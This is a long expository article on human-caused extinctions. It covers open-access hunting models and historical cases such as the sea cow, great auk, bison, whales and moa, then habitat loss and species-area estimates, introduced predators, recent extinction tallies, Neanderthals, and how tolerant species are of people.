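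Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, showed that a minimum viable population size also affects the owner's decision. A population just above that size grows so slowly that the profits from letting it recover are far in the future, so the owner may earn more by selling off the remaining animals, even at a low discount rate. By contrast, Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, found that when each extra animal caught brings in less than the one before, an owner with a large stock may preserve it even at a high discount rate. Past overhunting therefore makes a profit-seeking owner more likely to hunt the remaining animals to extinction.

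Rarity can also raise an animal's price. Franck Courchamp and colleagues described this in 2006 and called it the anthropogenic Allee effect, after the ecologist Warder Allee, who studied animals that do worse when there are few of them. If the price doubles each time the population halves, a day's hunting brings in half as many animals at twice the price, and the hunter's income doesn't fall. Hunting that is profitable at the start then stays profitable until the last animal is killed.

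The effect is plausible for trophies, luxury foods, exotic pets and collectors' specimens, which people want partly because few others have them. Fishers kept pursuing the Chinese bahaba, a large coastal fish, after catches had collapsed, because its dried swim bladder sold for more than its weight in gold. Fraser and colleagues cite work suggesting that trade in rare wild birds, along with habitat loss, could cause several extinctions. But the price has to rise at least as fast as the cost of finding the animals, and good figures for both are rare.

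In 2013 Trevor Branch and two co-authors described another route to extinction, which they called opportunistic exploitation. When a valuable species becomes too rare to pay for the trip, hunters switch to a more common one but still kill the rare animal whenever they meet it. The amount of hunting then no longer depends on the rare species' numbers, so the formula for constant effort applies, and the species dies out if hunters take a larger share each year than r. In the whale example, each ship takes 0.5% of the whales a year. A species growing at 5% a year can just survive nine ships, which take 4.5%, but it dies out if hunting another whale species supports eleven.

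### Sea cows, auks, pigeons, bison and whales

Steller's sea cow seems to fit this last pattern. By 1741 it lived only around the Commander Islands, east of Kamchatka. The ships that stopped there were seeking the furs of sea otters and other animals, and their crews killed sea cows for food. Sea cows were slow, apparently could not dive properly, and fed close to shore, and each yielded several tonnes of meat. The furs paid for the voyages, so hunters had no reason to stay away as sea cows grew scarce. Petr Yakovlev, a mining engineer who had seen the hunt, asked the Kamchatka authorities in 1755 to restrict it, without result.

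In 2006, Samuel Turvey and Claire Risley used the records of these voyages to estimate that hunters killed sea cows at more than seven times the sustainable rate. Many wounded animals escaped and died at sea, which wasted their meat. In 2016, James Estes and colleagues proposed a different cause, the loss of sea otters. Otters eat sea urchins, which eat kelp, the seaweed on which sea cows lived. Estes and colleagues calculated that the loss of otters could have starved the sea cows even if nobody had hunted them. Since hunting was already several times too heavy, it probably caused the extinction, and the loss of kelp may have sped it up.

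The great auk, a flightless seabird of the North Atlantic, spent most of its life at sea but came ashore each year to lay its single egg on a few islands that sailors knew well. On Funk Island, off Newfoundland, crews drove the birds into boats for meat and later killed them for feathers. The birds were easy to find even when few were left, because the survivors kept returning to the same places. By the nineteenth century, rarity had also made them valuable to museums and collectors. Fishermen killed the last known pair in 1844 on Eldey, an islet off Iceland, for a dealer who wanted specimens. A 2019 study of ancient DNA by Jessica Thomas and colleagues found no sign that the species had been declining before intensive hunting began.

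Passenger pigeons numbered in the billions in eastern North America, and few people expected them to run out. They nested in colonies that could cover many square kilometres. Taylor and Weder (2023), in *On the Economics of Extinction and Mass Extinctions*, link the pigeons' extinction to the telegraph, which brought hunters news of nestings quickly and so let each of them kill more birds. Railways then took the meat to the cities.

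Commercial hunting of passenger pigeons collapsed in the 1880s, when thousands of birds were still alive. The species kept shrinking, although by the open-access formula it should have recovered, and the last one, a captive called Martha, died in Cincinnati Zoo in 1914. The usual explanation is that the pigeons needed enormous flocks to breed, because predators could eat only a small fraction of the young in a huge colony but most of them in a small one. People had also cleared much of the forest that fed the birds, and the two causes are hard to separate.

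The American bison came nearly as close to extinction. Tens of millions lived on the Great Plains before European settlement, and habitat loss had reduced them by 1870. Then tanners in Europe learned to turn raw bison hides into strong industrial leather. Taylor and Weder attribute the slaughter that followed to this market. In an earlier study, Taylor estimated that traders exported about six million hides between 1871 and 1883, and that the price fell little because European buyers could absorb them all. Hunters shot whole groups from a distance, since bison often stood still when one of them fell. A count in 1889 found about a thousand alive, including captives. Hide hunters had quit when the trips stopped paying, as the model predicts, but so few bison were left that the species' survival also depended on ranchers and officials who protected them.

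Whales are the clearest case of open access, since nobody owned them and most lived outside any country's waters. Dutch and British ships killed nearly all the bowhead whales between Greenland and Svalbard, though a few hundred still live there. Allen and Keay (2004) asked whether a regulator who cared only about the Dutch industry's profits would have saved them. They found that it would have under the usual assumptions of fisheries models, but that under assumptions closer to the historical facts, no regulation could have both raised profits and preserved the whales. This supports Clark's view that self-interest can't be relied on to save a slow-growing species, even where someone is in charge.

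In other cases, economically optimal harvesting would have saved the whales. *Economics and the Resumption of Commercial Whaling* calculated an optimal stock of 51,000 to 59,000 whales, with a catch of 1,600 to 1,750, even when the price was high compared with the cost.

The Antarctic blue whale is the main example of opportunistic exploitation. Branch and colleagues estimated in 2004 that whaling cut its population from about 239,000 to 360 by the early 1970s. By the 1950s there were too few blue whales to sustain the fleets, which mostly hunted fin whales and later sei whales but killed any blue whale they came across. The International Whaling Commission made this worse by setting a single quota in "blue whale units". One blue whale counted as two fin whales or six sei whales, so a fleet could fill its quota with the rarest species. The commission banned the killing of blue whales in the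 1960s, but Soviet ships secretly continued for some years.

### Moa and the Ice Age mammals

Hunters could exterminate species without ships or guns. The nine species of moa, the largest of which weighed over 200 kilograms, died out within about 150 years of Polynesians settling New Zealand around 1300. Richard Holdaway and Chris Jacomb calculated in 2000 that hunting and habitat loss could have wiped them out in under a century. Holdaway and others later estimated that New Zealand had about one person per 100 square kilometres at the time.

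Archaeologists have found large numbers of butchered moa at early settlements. Morten Allentoft and colleagues examined DNA from 281 moa in 2014 and found no decline in the 4,000 years before people came, so the birds were unlikely to have been dying out already. The settlers also burned forests and brought dogs and rats. In 2024 Sean Tomlinson and colleagues reconstructed how the moa species retreated, and concluded that they disappeared at different speeds but all survived longest in the cold, remote mountains that people used least.

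Scientists have disagreed for more than half a century about whether people also exterminated the great mammals of the Ice Age. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, the world lost mammoths, giant ground sloths, giant kangaroos and many others. In a 2024 review, Jens-Christian Svenning and colleagues counted at least 161 extinct species of large mammal. Of the 57 plant-eating species that weighed more than a tonne, 11 survive. The losses varied widely by continent. Anthony Barnosky and colleagues estimated in 2004 that Australia lost about 88% of its genera of large mammals, South America 83%, North America 72%, Eurasia 36% and Africa 18%.

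This pattern roughly follows the arrival of modern humans. Large animals in Africa had lived alongside people and their ancestors for millions of years, while those in Australia and the Americas met skilled hunters suddenly. Smith (1975), in *The Primitive Hunter Culture, Pleistocene Extinction, and the Rise of Agriculture*, explained the losses with the economics of open access, arguing that herd animals were easy to hunt, very valuable to kill, slow to breed and owned by nobody. In 2001 John Alroy simulated hunters spreading through North America and killing whatever they met. The simulation correctly predicted the survival or extinction of 32 of 41 species.

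Researchers who attribute the extinctions to climate point out that many North American species disappeared as the climate swung sharply at the end of the last ice age. Mathew Stewart, Christopher Carleton and Huw Groucutt reported in 2021 that declines there tracked temperature and not the growth of the human population. They and others also stress how little direct evidence of hunting exists. North America has only about fifteen widely accepted sites where people killed or butchered animals that later died out, and these sites involve five of the more than thirty kinds of animal that disappeared.

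The main problem with a purely climatic explanation is that the same animals had survived earlier climate swings of similar size. It would also have to explain why some animals survived longer on islands that people had not reached. Mammoths lived on Wrangel Island in the Arctic until about 4,000 years ago, long after they had died out on the mainland, and ground sloths survived in the Caribbean until around the time people arrived there. In 2023, Juraj Bergman and colleagues used the genomes of 139 living species of large mammal to trace their past population sizes. Most had declined over the past 50,000 years, and the spread of modern humans explained the timing better than climate did.

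Newer evidence has strengthened the case for hunting as a cause of extinction in the Americas. In 2024 James Chatters and colleagues analysed the bones of a child who died in Montana about 12,800 years ago while still partly breastfed. The bone chemistry implied that the mother ate mostly large animals, and that mammoth made up around 40% of her diet, though this evidence comes from only one family. In 2025 Luciano Prates and colleagues studied bones from twenty sites in southern South America and found that now-extinct giant animals were the main prey there before about 11,600 years ago, which undercuts the idea that people hunted them only occasionally.

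A cut in the leg bone of a giant kangaroo from Mammoth Cave, Australia, was long among the best signs that people butchered such animals. Michael Archer and colleagues reported in 2025 that someone made the cut after the bone had dried and cracked, perhaps while collecting fossils. This removes one piece of evidence for hunting but doesn't show that hunting didn't happen.

Part of the disagreement is about how much hunting and climate each contributed. In 2024, Damien Fordham and colleagues modelled 52,000 years of woolly rhinoceros history and found that light but persistent hunting, together with cold that broke up the animal's range, best explained its extinction. In the harvest model, a worse climate lowers the carrying capacity, K, and often the growth rate, r, so a hunting toll that a population could once bear can exceed its growth. On present evidence, people were probably decisive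 on islands and in the Americas and Australia, while climate probably played a larger part in northern Eurasia.

### Slow breeding and lack of fear

In a simple hunting model, a species dies out if qE stays above r, where r is the population's maximum growth rate, E is hunting effort and q is the fraction of the population killed per unit of effort. Hunters therefore exterminate a species when their effort stays above r/q. Slow breeding lowers r, and lack of fear raises q because an animal that doesn't flee is easier to kill. Halving r or doubling q halves the effort needed.

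There is better evidence that slow breeding made animals vulnerable to extinction than that large size did. Christopher Johnson compared the mammals that died out in the last Ice Age with those that survived, and reported in 2002 that slow breeders were the likeliest to disappear, whatever their size. Large animals suffered most because they mostly breed slowly. The slow breeders that survived tended to be hard for hunters to find, because they lived in trees, in dense forest or on high mountains, or came out at night. Moa, which took up to ten years to reach full size, and the sea cow, which probably had one calf at a time, were also slow breeders.

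In Taylor and Weder's model, species harvested for the same market die out in order, the slowest breeders first. The gaps between extinctions grow longer because each remaining species is harder to exterminate than the one before. They conclude that neither concentrated demand nor gradual habitat loss would easily cause a mass extinction alone, though the two together could.

Lack of fear is harder to measure in extinct animals, and it may not last. Joel Berger and colleagues studied moose in Wyoming that had lived for decades without wolves and bears. When the predators returned, the moose at first did not react to signs of them, but mothers that lost calves became wary within a generation. If Ice Age animals learned as quickly, lack of fear would have exposed them mainly in the first years after people arrived. Fast breeders could have made up the losses, but slow breeders might not have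 had time to.

The great auk and the passenger pigeon were easy to catch because of where and how they bred, so wariness would have done little to protect them. The great auk had to nest on land, and the passenger pigeon, though it could fly, bred in large, conspicuous colonies.

### What ownership changed

*Whales for Sale* contrasts whales with cats, dogs, chickens, cows and horses. People value all of these animals, but only the whales had no owner, and the paper argues that an owner has a strong reason to keep the animals from dying out. The goat herders who first spared their females acted on that reason. In the paper's whale example, ownership at a 5% discount rate raises the surviving population from 10,000 to 25,000.

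An owner can also gain by waiting. Clark and colleagues conclude that an owner who takes over a badly depleted fishery should normally close it until the fish recover. *New insights from the canonical fisheries model* (Nævdal and Skonhoft, 2018) shows that this holds even for shoaling fish that cost no more to catch when they are rare, provided the discount rate is below the growth rate. But a whaler in the Antarctic or a hide hunter on the plains who stopped would have left the animals to someone else.

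Chickens are a poor comparison for whales, however, because a flock can grow many times faster than an investment, so no plausible discount rate would make it profitable to sell the last hen. Chickens were also practical to own, because people could pen them and keep thieves out. According to Fraser and colleagues, property rights work only if someone owns the resource, can exclude others, can transfer it and can enforce the claim. Until the twentieth century, no one could have met the last three requirements for an animal that crosses oceans.

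The vicuña, a wild relative of the llama, shows that people can benefit from keeping animals alive without owning or breeding them. Hunters nearly exterminated it for its very fine wool, but Fraser and colleagues report that it recovered when Andean communities gained the right to shear wild vicuñas and sell the fibre. Unlike whales, which whalers had to kill before they could sell them, vicuñas can be shorn again as their wool regrows.

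In 1994 the economist Timothy Swanson extended the argument by treating a species as one asset among many, competing for land and care as well as money. In his account, even a useful species with a secure owner can be displaced if something else earns more from the same land. On the Great Plains, cattle took over the grass that had fed the bison. Cattle had owners and buyers for their meat, and were easier to handle.

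## Extinction as a side effect

The ranchers who put cattle on the bison's grassland knew about the bison, but people displaced many other species there, and almost everywhere else they settled, without considering them. People cause such incidental extinctions by taking over the land or water where a species lives, bringing in a predator or disease that it cannot withstand, or removing another species that it needs.

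### The locust and the plough

Farmers probably destroyed the Rocky Mountain locust, a species of grasshopper, with their ploughs. In some years it bred in enormous numbers and swarmed over the plains. In 1875 Albert Child, a weather observer in Nebraska, watched one swarm pass for five days. By timing it and telegraphing other towns, he estimated that it covered 198,000 square miles, an area larger than California. Estimates of the number of insects in it run into the trillions. Swarms stripped wheat and maize to the ground, and settlers reported that the locusts ate the wool off live sheep.

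Missouri paid bounties for locusts and their eggs by the bushel. Nebraska required men between 16 and 60 to spend at least two days killing young locusts or pay a fine. Farmers dragged metal pans coated with tar across their fields. These efforts killed huge numbers of locusts, but far more survived. The great swarms ended in the late 1870s for reasons that had little to do with the campaign, and the locust then became scarce. Norman Criddle, a naturalist, caught the last known live specimens in Manitoba in 1902, but entomologists did not realise for years that the species was extinct.

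Some people suspected that the locust hadn't gone extinct. Certain grasshoppers change shape and colour when crowded, so the locust might have been the swarming form of a species that still lives on the plains. Comparisons of anatomy, and later of DNA from museum specimens, pointed to a separate species.

In 1990 Jeffrey Lockwood and Larry DeBrey proposed that settlers had wiped out the Rocky Mountain locust by farming the places where it bred. Between outbreaks, they argued, the locust retreated to river valleys in the northern Rockies, where females laid their eggs in the top few centimetres of soil. Settlers moved into the same valleys in the 1880s and 1890s for their water and good land. They ploughed up the eggs, flooded them with irrigation water, let cattle trample the banks and planted alfalfa, which young locusts do badly on. The valleys were a tiny part of the area that the swarms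 had covered, so a fairly small number of farmers could ruin most of the breeding ground.

The evidence is circumstantial. The dates and places match, but nobody watched the eggs being destroyed or knew that it mattered. The main rival explanation is a change in climate, but locusts frozen into glaciers in Wyoming and Montana show that the species had been swarming for centuries and had survived earlier climate changes.

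If Lockwood and DeBrey are right, the farmers accidentally met one of Bomford and O'Brien's conditions for eradication, that every breeding female be at risk. They ploughed the locusts' breeding grounds when the locusts were breeding almost nowhere else. The campaigns of the 1870s could never meet this condition because they attacked the locusts when they were most numerous and most widespread.

### How many species a lost habitat costs

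Biologists seldom know where a species breeds as precisely as that. To estimate what land clearance costs in species they usually rely on a regularity that ecologists have known for about a century: larger areas hold more species, but the number of species rises more slowly than the area. The standard formula is

S = cA^z

S is the number of species and A is the area. The constant c is the number of species in one unit of area, which depends on the region and the kind of organism. The exponent z sets how quickly the number of species rises as the area grows. When people clear part of a habitat, c cancels out, and *Improving extinction projections across scales and habitats using the countryside species-area relationship* gives the predicted share of species lost as

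1 − (area remaining / original area)^z

Ecologists often take z, the exponent in the species-area relationship, to be about 0.25. If people clear 90% of a forest, it would eventually keep 0.1^0.25, or about 56%, of its species and lose the other 44%. The predicted share depends heavily on z.

| Habitat cleared | Species lost if z = 0.15 | Species lost if z = 0.25 | Species lost if z = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
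| 50% | 10% | 16% | 22% |
| 90% | 29% | 44% | 55% |
| 99% | 50% | 68% | 80% |

Clearing the first half of a habitat therefore costs relatively few species, and each further hectare costs more than the one before.

In 1995 Stuart Pimm and Robert Askins tested the formula on the forests of the eastern United States, which settlers had cut to about half their original extent. For a loss of that size, it predicts that 16% of species will die out. About 160 bird species lived in these forests, but only 28 lived nowhere else and so could be wiped out by the clearance. Sixteen percent of 28 is between four and five, and four of the 28 had died out or almost certainly had. The match is partly luck, though, because one of the four was the passenger pigeon, which hunters had a large part in destroying.

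Elsewhere the formula has predicted far more extinctions than anyone has recorded. In 2011 Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell argued that it always predicts too many. A surveyor working outward from one point records a species on finding its first individual, but to eliminate the species, people have to clear the land under its last individual, which usually means a larger area. The two researchers therefore preferred to count only the species that live entirely inside the cleared part.

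Keil, Storch and Jetz (2015), in *On the decline of biodiversity due to area loss*, showed that the species-area formula does not always overestimate extinctions from habitat loss. They took the ranges of amphibians, birds and mammals in nine large regions on four continents and simulated clearing land from the edges inward, from the middle outward, or at random. Clearing inward eliminated the most species and clearing at random the fewest. Amphibians tend to have small ranges, and their losses from inward clearing were almost proportional to the area cleared, so clearing half the land would eliminate nearly half the species. The formula predicts a loss of only 16% when its exponent, z, is 0.25.

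Real clearance follows none of these patterns exactly. Takashina and Kusumoto (2026), in *Species Extinction Curves Under Emergent Spatiotemporal Land‐Use Processes*, modelled clearings that start in many places, spread and merge. Species losses came later than with clearance from a single starting point, then rose more sharply. They also point out that a species may die out while some of its habitat remains. A method that counts a species as extinct only once its whole range is gone can therefore predict too few extinctions.

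Local losses also far outnumber extinctions. Keinath, De Silva and colleagues (2024), in *High levels of species' extirpation in an urban environment*, examined records for 9,498 species in Berlin and found that 16% had disappeared from the city. The figure for Germany as a whole is 2.7%, and only three of the species lost from Germany, all freshwater fish, are extinct worldwide, so most of the species Berlin has lost survive elsewhere. The researchers could not tell how much of Berlin's higher rate was due to its small size and how much to its being heavily built up.

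### The delay

When people clear a forest, some of the species they doom may survive for generations in remnants too small to support them. Ecologists call the number of species still expected to die out the extinction debt. By some estimates people have cleared nearly 90% of Brazil's Atlantic Forest, yet biologists have recorded only a few extinctions among its birds. In 1996 Thomas Brooks and Andrew Balmford found that the number of bird extinctions predicted from the loss of forest was close to the number of threatened bird species that live only there. Two of the forest's birds, the cryptic treehunter and the Alagoas foliage-gleaner, have since been declared extinct.

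Halley, Monokrousos and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamics of extinction debt across five taxonomic groups*, pooled many studies to find how long an extinction debt takes to fall by half. It took longer in larger areas. For mammals, birds, reptiles and plants, the time rose roughly with the square root of the average number of individuals per species before the clearance. If one forest had a hundred times as many individuals per species as another, its debt would take about ten times as long to halve.

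Extinction debt, the future loss of species caused by past habitat loss, may be worldwide. Chen and Peng (2017), in *Evidence and mapping of extinction debts*, found that the number of forest reptile, amphibian and mammal species in a place matches the forest cover of the 1500s better than that of the 2000s. They infer that many species will disappear before the number matches the forest that is left. That is plausible, but forest cover in the 1500s also reflects where the climate suits forest, and climate could affect the number of species for other reasons.

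### Predators and diseases that people brought

Introduced predators can quickly wipe out island species. Lyall's wren was a tiny songbird that seems to have been flightless. Rats that came with the Polynesians had probably exterminated it on the New Zealand mainland, but it survived on Stephens Island, in Cook Strait. The government built a lighthouse there, and in 1894 someone landed a pregnant cat. The assistant keeper, David Lyall, sent some of the birds that the cats killed to ornithologists, who recognised a new species. The wren was extinct within a few years.

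The brown tree snake reached Guam in the 1940s, probably in military cargo, and by the 1980s it had eliminated most of the island's forest birds, including the Guam flycatcher, which lived nowhere else. In Hawaii, according to The Wildlife Society's *Invasives are the primary cause of global extinctions in past five centuries*, cats and other introduced species helped wipe out a whole genus of birds, the ʻōʻōs. Introduced mosquitoes also spread bird malaria there. Disease probably killed off Maclear's rat on Christmas Island, and its flea and tick disappeared with it. Black rats arrived by ship in 1899 carrying a blood parasite, and within a few years the native rats had vanished.

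People introduced some of these predators deliberately to control pests. They had brought the giant African snail to the Pacific as food, and it became a crop pest. From the 1950s, officials on several islands released the rosy wolfsnail, a Florida snail that eats other snails. In French Polynesia it left most of the giant African snails alone and ate the native tree snails, exterminating dozens of species.

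A predator can wipe out its prey if it has other food to live on. On Macquarie Island, south of New Zealand, cats and a native parakeet lived together for about sixty years. Then in 1879 sealers released rabbits for food, and the parakeet disappeared within about a dozen years, most likely because rabbits fed the cats through the winter and left many more of them to eat parakeets. Whalers likewise kept killing blue whales after they became rare, because fin whales paid for the voyage.

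### Species that went with another

Polynesian settlers ate the moa to extinction, and Haast's eagle, a giant bird that hunted moa, died out too. Losing its prey was enough to wipe out the eagle, even if the settlers never killed one. Such effects can pass through several species. Myxomatosis, a virus that farmers helped to spread, killed most of Britain's rabbits in the 1950s. With fewer rabbits grazing, the grass grew tall and shaded the ground, which drove out a species of red ant that needs warm soil. Caterpillars of the large blue butterfly grow up inside that ant's nests, and by 1979 the butterfly was extinct in Britain, though it survived in continental Europe.

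Parasites are the most dependent of all, and the California condor's louse is the best-known one to disappear. Entomologists described it in 1963 as *Colpocephalum californici*. It was a chewing louse, which lives on feathers and flakes of skin and rarely does a healthy bird much harm. By 1982 only 22 condors were left, and in 1987 biologists caught the last wild one. Keepers then routinely deloused the captive birds.

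The way keepers raised the chicks might have wiped out the louse anyway. Bird lice mostly spread by contact, especially from parents to their young in the nest. Keepers took away many of the eggs, which made the adults lay again. They hatched these eggs in incubators and fed the chicks with hand puppets shaped like condors, so the chicks never touched a bird that could have infested them. There are now more than 500 condors, and apparently none of them has the louse.

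No one knows when the last condor louse died, because nobody was counting them. The species could have died out earlier, when so few condors remained that chance alone might have ended it. It might also survive on another bird, though no second host is known. In 1999 Dale Clayton and Roger Price reported that a louse of the passenger pigeon, which entomologists had long believed extinct along with its host, also lives on the still common band-tailed pigeon.

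In 2004 Lian Pin Koh and colleagues estimated that about 200 species had died out because their hosts did, and that another 6,300 would follow if the hosts then endangered died out. They based this on how many hosts each parasite, pollinator or plant-eating insect can use. Hardly any of the 200 are on an official list of extinct species.

### What 912 extinctions had in common

Saban and Wiens's *Unpacking the extinction crisis* (2025) is the most complete attempt to sort recorded extinctions by place and cause. It covers 912 plant and animal species that died out in the past 500 years, with the most losses among molluscs and some groups of land vertebrates. According to the Arizona Daily Star, 65% of the 912 lived only on islands. Wiens and Saban's related study of extinct genera estimates that about 20% of all plant and animal species are confined to islands, so an island species was roughly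 seven times as likely to die out as a mainland one. Mongabay reports that Hawaii had almost a quarter of the island losses and that three-quarters of the continental losses were in fresh water.

Saban and Wiens found that introduced species were the most common cause of extinction on islands, while habitat loss was the main cause on continents. Anthony (2025) reports in *Extinctions and Optimism* that these two causes together accounted for more than two-thirds of all the extinctions.

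Other tallies attribute different shares of extinctions to introduced species, mainly because many extinctions had more than one cause. Tim Blackburn and two colleagues found in 2019 that introduced species contributed to about 300 of 953 extinctions, or nearly a third, and were the only recorded cause of 42% of those 300. Tim Doherty and colleagues reported in 2016 that introduced predators contributed to 58% of bird, mammal and reptile extinctions.

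The species now in danger are a different set. Most live on continents, and habitat loss is their main threat. The same split shows up in government lists of endangered plants, which Prosser and Brain (2024), in *Where have all the flowers gone?*, compared for two countries. In the United States introduced species were the main cause of decline for 407 plants, nearly as many as habitat alteration and development combined. In Canada they were the main cause for 40 plants, against 116 for the other two. Nearly half of the American plants are in the government's Pacific region, mostly in Hawaii and Guam, and Canada has no tropical islands. (Brain works for Syngenta, which makes pesticides, but the comparison does not turn on those.)

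The contrast between past and present is less sharp on islands. *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* finds that introduced species are still the main danger to island birds, mammals and reptiles. Direct killing is the most common threat when researchers count shrinking populations instead of threatened species. *Halting predicted vertebrate declines requires tackling multiple drivers of biodiversity loss* covers 3,129 vertebrate populations, of which exploitation affected 31%, habitat loss 27% and introduced species 6%.

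### Have extinctions slowed?

Saban and Wiens's most disputed finding is that extinctions peaked about a century ago and have since declined. For each group, they compared the number of extinctions in each of the twelve decades from the 1900s to the 2010s, and no group showed a significant increase. Stolte, writing for the University of Arizona, lists land vertebrates among the groups with falling rates, along with plants and arthropods (insects, spiders, crustaceans and their relatives). But in Saban and Wiens's results, the decline was statistically significant only for plants and arthropods, not for birds, mammals or all species combined. The evidence that extinctions have not accelerated is therefore stronger than the evidence that they have slowed.

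The dates are a weakness too. Saban and Wiens dated each extinction mainly by when the species was last seen, as Butler (2025) notes in *What a new analysis of extinction data tells us*. The Azorean moth that IUCN declared extinct in 2026 would count toward the decade of its only capture, the 1900s. Late additions like this raise the old peak and make recent decades appear to have few extinctions. Wiens and Saban reply, in the study of genera, that delays in listing can hardly explain a decline lasting more than a hundred years. That answers the objection for birds and mammals, which people watch closely, but it is less convincing for insects, many of which nobody has looked for since the collectors of the peak period.

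Robert Cowie, Philippe Bouchet and Benoît Fontaine object to how Wiens and Saban measure total extinctions. Assessors have examined about 6,000 mollusc species and found about 300, or 5%, extinct, but tens of thousands of others remain unexamined. Extrapolating from molluscs, the three estimate that 7.5 to 13% of all known species, or 150,000 to 260,000, have gone extinct since about 1500, an estimate they call bold.

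That figure may well be too high. Wiens and Saban found 32 insect genera, some with hundreds of living species, in which the only species IUCN had assessed was extinct. People seem to submit an insect for assessment partly because they think the species is extinct. Still, nobody disputes that many extinctions go unrecorded. The University of Vienna's *Shining a Light on "Dark Extinctions"* calls them the rule rather than the exception.

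Paul Ehrlich and Gerardo Ceballos, who argued in 2023 that a mass extinction had begun, think the count of extinct species is the wrong measure. Ehrlich told Science News, for *A sixth mass extinction?*, that the count means nothing "if you're losing all the insects except a small population of each one". Extinction debt supports their view to some extent. If most of today's damage comes from habitat loss on continents, and species take decades or centuries to die out afterward, the extinction rate could fall for a hundred years while the number of doomed species rose.

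Saban and Wiens attribute the slowdown in extinctions partly to conservation and partly to the earlier loss of the most vulnerable island species. They also caution against using past extinctions to predict either a rise or a fall in future ones. Wiens told Science News that climate change could still eliminate 30 or 40% of species in the next century.

Comparing extinction rates with those of the distant past is also difficult, because a measured rate depends on the length of time it covers. At the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago, some 95% of species died out. *Humans rank 2nd of 31 episodes for speed of biosphere loss* (2026) describes a new synthesis that converts this loss into a rate of about 15 extinctions a year per million species, compared with more than 100 today. But the Permian losses took many thousands of years, and an average over that time hides any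 short bursts. Comparing total losses avoids this problem. On that basis, Hatfield (2025) judges in *Contextualising anthropogenic extinctions* that the losses of the past 130,000 years are probably the greatest since an asteroid ended the age of dinosaurs, though well short of a mass extinction.

### Neanderthals

People may also have displaced their closest relatives. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago. In 2014 Tom Higham and colleagues used improved dates from sites across Europe to estimate that Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped there for 2,600 to 5,400 years.

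The timing suggests that modern humans contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction, and the usual explanation is competition. Both hunted the same large animals, and modern humans may have had larger and better-connected groups. There is little evidence that modern humans killed Neanderthals, though one Neanderthal skeleton from Shanidar Cave in Iraq has a rib wound that a thrown spear could have made.

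Others think Neanderthals were close to dying out anyway. Genetic studies suggest that only a few thousand of them were breeding at any time, in scattered groups. In 2019, Krist Vaesen and colleagues used simulations to show that inbreeding, trouble finding mates and chance could have ended such a population within 10,000 years, with no modern humans present. But Neanderthal numbers had been low for a very long time, and they had lived through several ice ages, so this does not explain why they disappeared when they did.

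Neanderthals did not disappear completely, since most people with ancestors from outside Africa get 1 to 2% of their DNA from them. Two genetic studies published in 2024 put most of the interbreeding between about 50,000 and 43,000 years ago. By the textbook definition of a species, Neanderthals and modern humans were therefore one species, and no species died out. Joshua Akey and colleagues have proposed that the larger modern human population gradually absorbed the Neanderthals.

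Absorption into modern human groups probably does not fully explain the Neanderthals' disappearance. Geneticists have read the genomes of some of the last Neanderthals in Europe, and none of those individuals had recent modern human ancestors. No one alive today seems to carry Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA, which passes only from mothers, or a Neanderthal Y chromosome, which passes only from fathers to sons. Some bands may have joined the modern humans, while others may have lost their hunting grounds to them or died out before meeting any. Nothing is known about what either group intended.

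### Who was vulnerable

A small range was the most common trait among species that people exterminated as a side effect. One set of pumps can wipe out a snail that lives in a single lake, however fast it breeds. Ranges are also small on islands. Islands make up only 3.5% of the world's land, but Whittaker (2017) estimates that they hold 15 to 20% of its land species. Lakes and rivers isolate their animals much as islands do, since a fish cannot cross dry land when its water goes bad. That probably helps to explain why so many continental extinctions were in fresh water.

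Isolation also changes the animals. Fernández-Palacios (2021) describes how island species tend to lose their defences, spread less readily and lay fewer eggs, traits that serve them well enough until predators such as rats or cats arrive. Ground-nesting birds that have never met a mammal are especially exposed, and their lack of fear has made them easy prey for both introduced predators and hunters.

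Specialised needs endanger a species most when people take over its habitat. In 2000 Ian Owens and Peter Bennett compared 95 families of birds. The families threatened by hunting or introduced predators tended to be large-bodied birds that bred slowly, while those threatened by habitat loss tended to be small birds that used few kinds of habitat. Slow breeding contributed greatly to the extinction of the sea cow and the moa, but it is little help in predicting which birds will die out when a forest is cleared.

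Large numbers did not protect a species either. The Rocky Mountain locust bred fast and its swarms ranged over half a continent, but between swarms it lived only in a small area, which made it as vulnerable as an island bird.

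## Species left alone and species that gained

People have never hunted, farmed or tried to exterminate most species. Ignored species have met three different fates. Human activity barely touches some, such as microbes in rock a kilometre or more underground. It harms others without anyone noticing, as when pumps dry up a spring inhabited by snails that scientists have not yet named. Still others, including the house mouse, benefit from people who never meant to help them.

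People can be equally indifferent in all three cases, so their attitude can't explain the difference. The outcome depends more on how far human activity reaches and how well the species copes with it.

### A scale of tolerance

Lord and colleagues define domestication as evolution in response to a human-made niche. They grade populations by how much human disturbance each can tolerate, that is, any change people make to a place, such as ploughing, logging or building.

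| Step | Where the population does well | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obligate recluse | where people cause no disturbance | wolves in far northern Canada |
| Human avoider | where disturbance is rare | some African wildcats, on thinly populated ranches |
| Human tolerant | where disturbance is occasional | coyotes |
| Human exploiter | where disturbance is constant, though it could live without it | red foxes |
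| Obligate synanthrope, or domestic | only where disturbance is constant | house sparrows |

Red foxes live in wild country, but they reach higher densities near people, where they find food and meet fewer coyotes. If towns and farms vanished, the foxes would survive, whereas an obligate synanthrope, a species that depends on people, would starve, be outcompeted or be killed by predators.

The scale applies to populations, so one species can appear at several steps. Polecats hunt around farms and rubbish dumps across most of their range without depending on them, but in the coldest parts they need warm buildings to survive the winter. House mice can sometimes live wild, according to *Pests or prey?*, a 2023 study of a Norse settlement in Orkney, but outside their original range they mostly depend on settlements.

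A population's place on the scale does not indicate what people want for it. Pest controllers kill bed bugs, which probably can't live without human buildings. Hardly anyone wishes the dwarf stag beetle harm, but it needs old dead logs found only in undisturbed forest and now lives on a single mountain.

### What kept species out of reach

Distance has protected the animals of the deep sea better than almost any others. Water more than 200 metres deep covers about two-thirds of the planet, and Katherine Bell and colleagues estimated in 2025 that people had seen less than 0.001% of the floor beneath it. Pollution has still reached some of these animals. In 2017 Alan Jamieson and colleagues reported industrial chemicals called PCBs in amphipods, shrimp-like scavengers, from two of the deepest trenches in the Pacific. Some amphipods from the Mariana Trench contained fifty times as much PCB as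 crabs from paddy fields beside one of China's most polluted rivers. Nobody has shown that the chemicals harm the amphipods.

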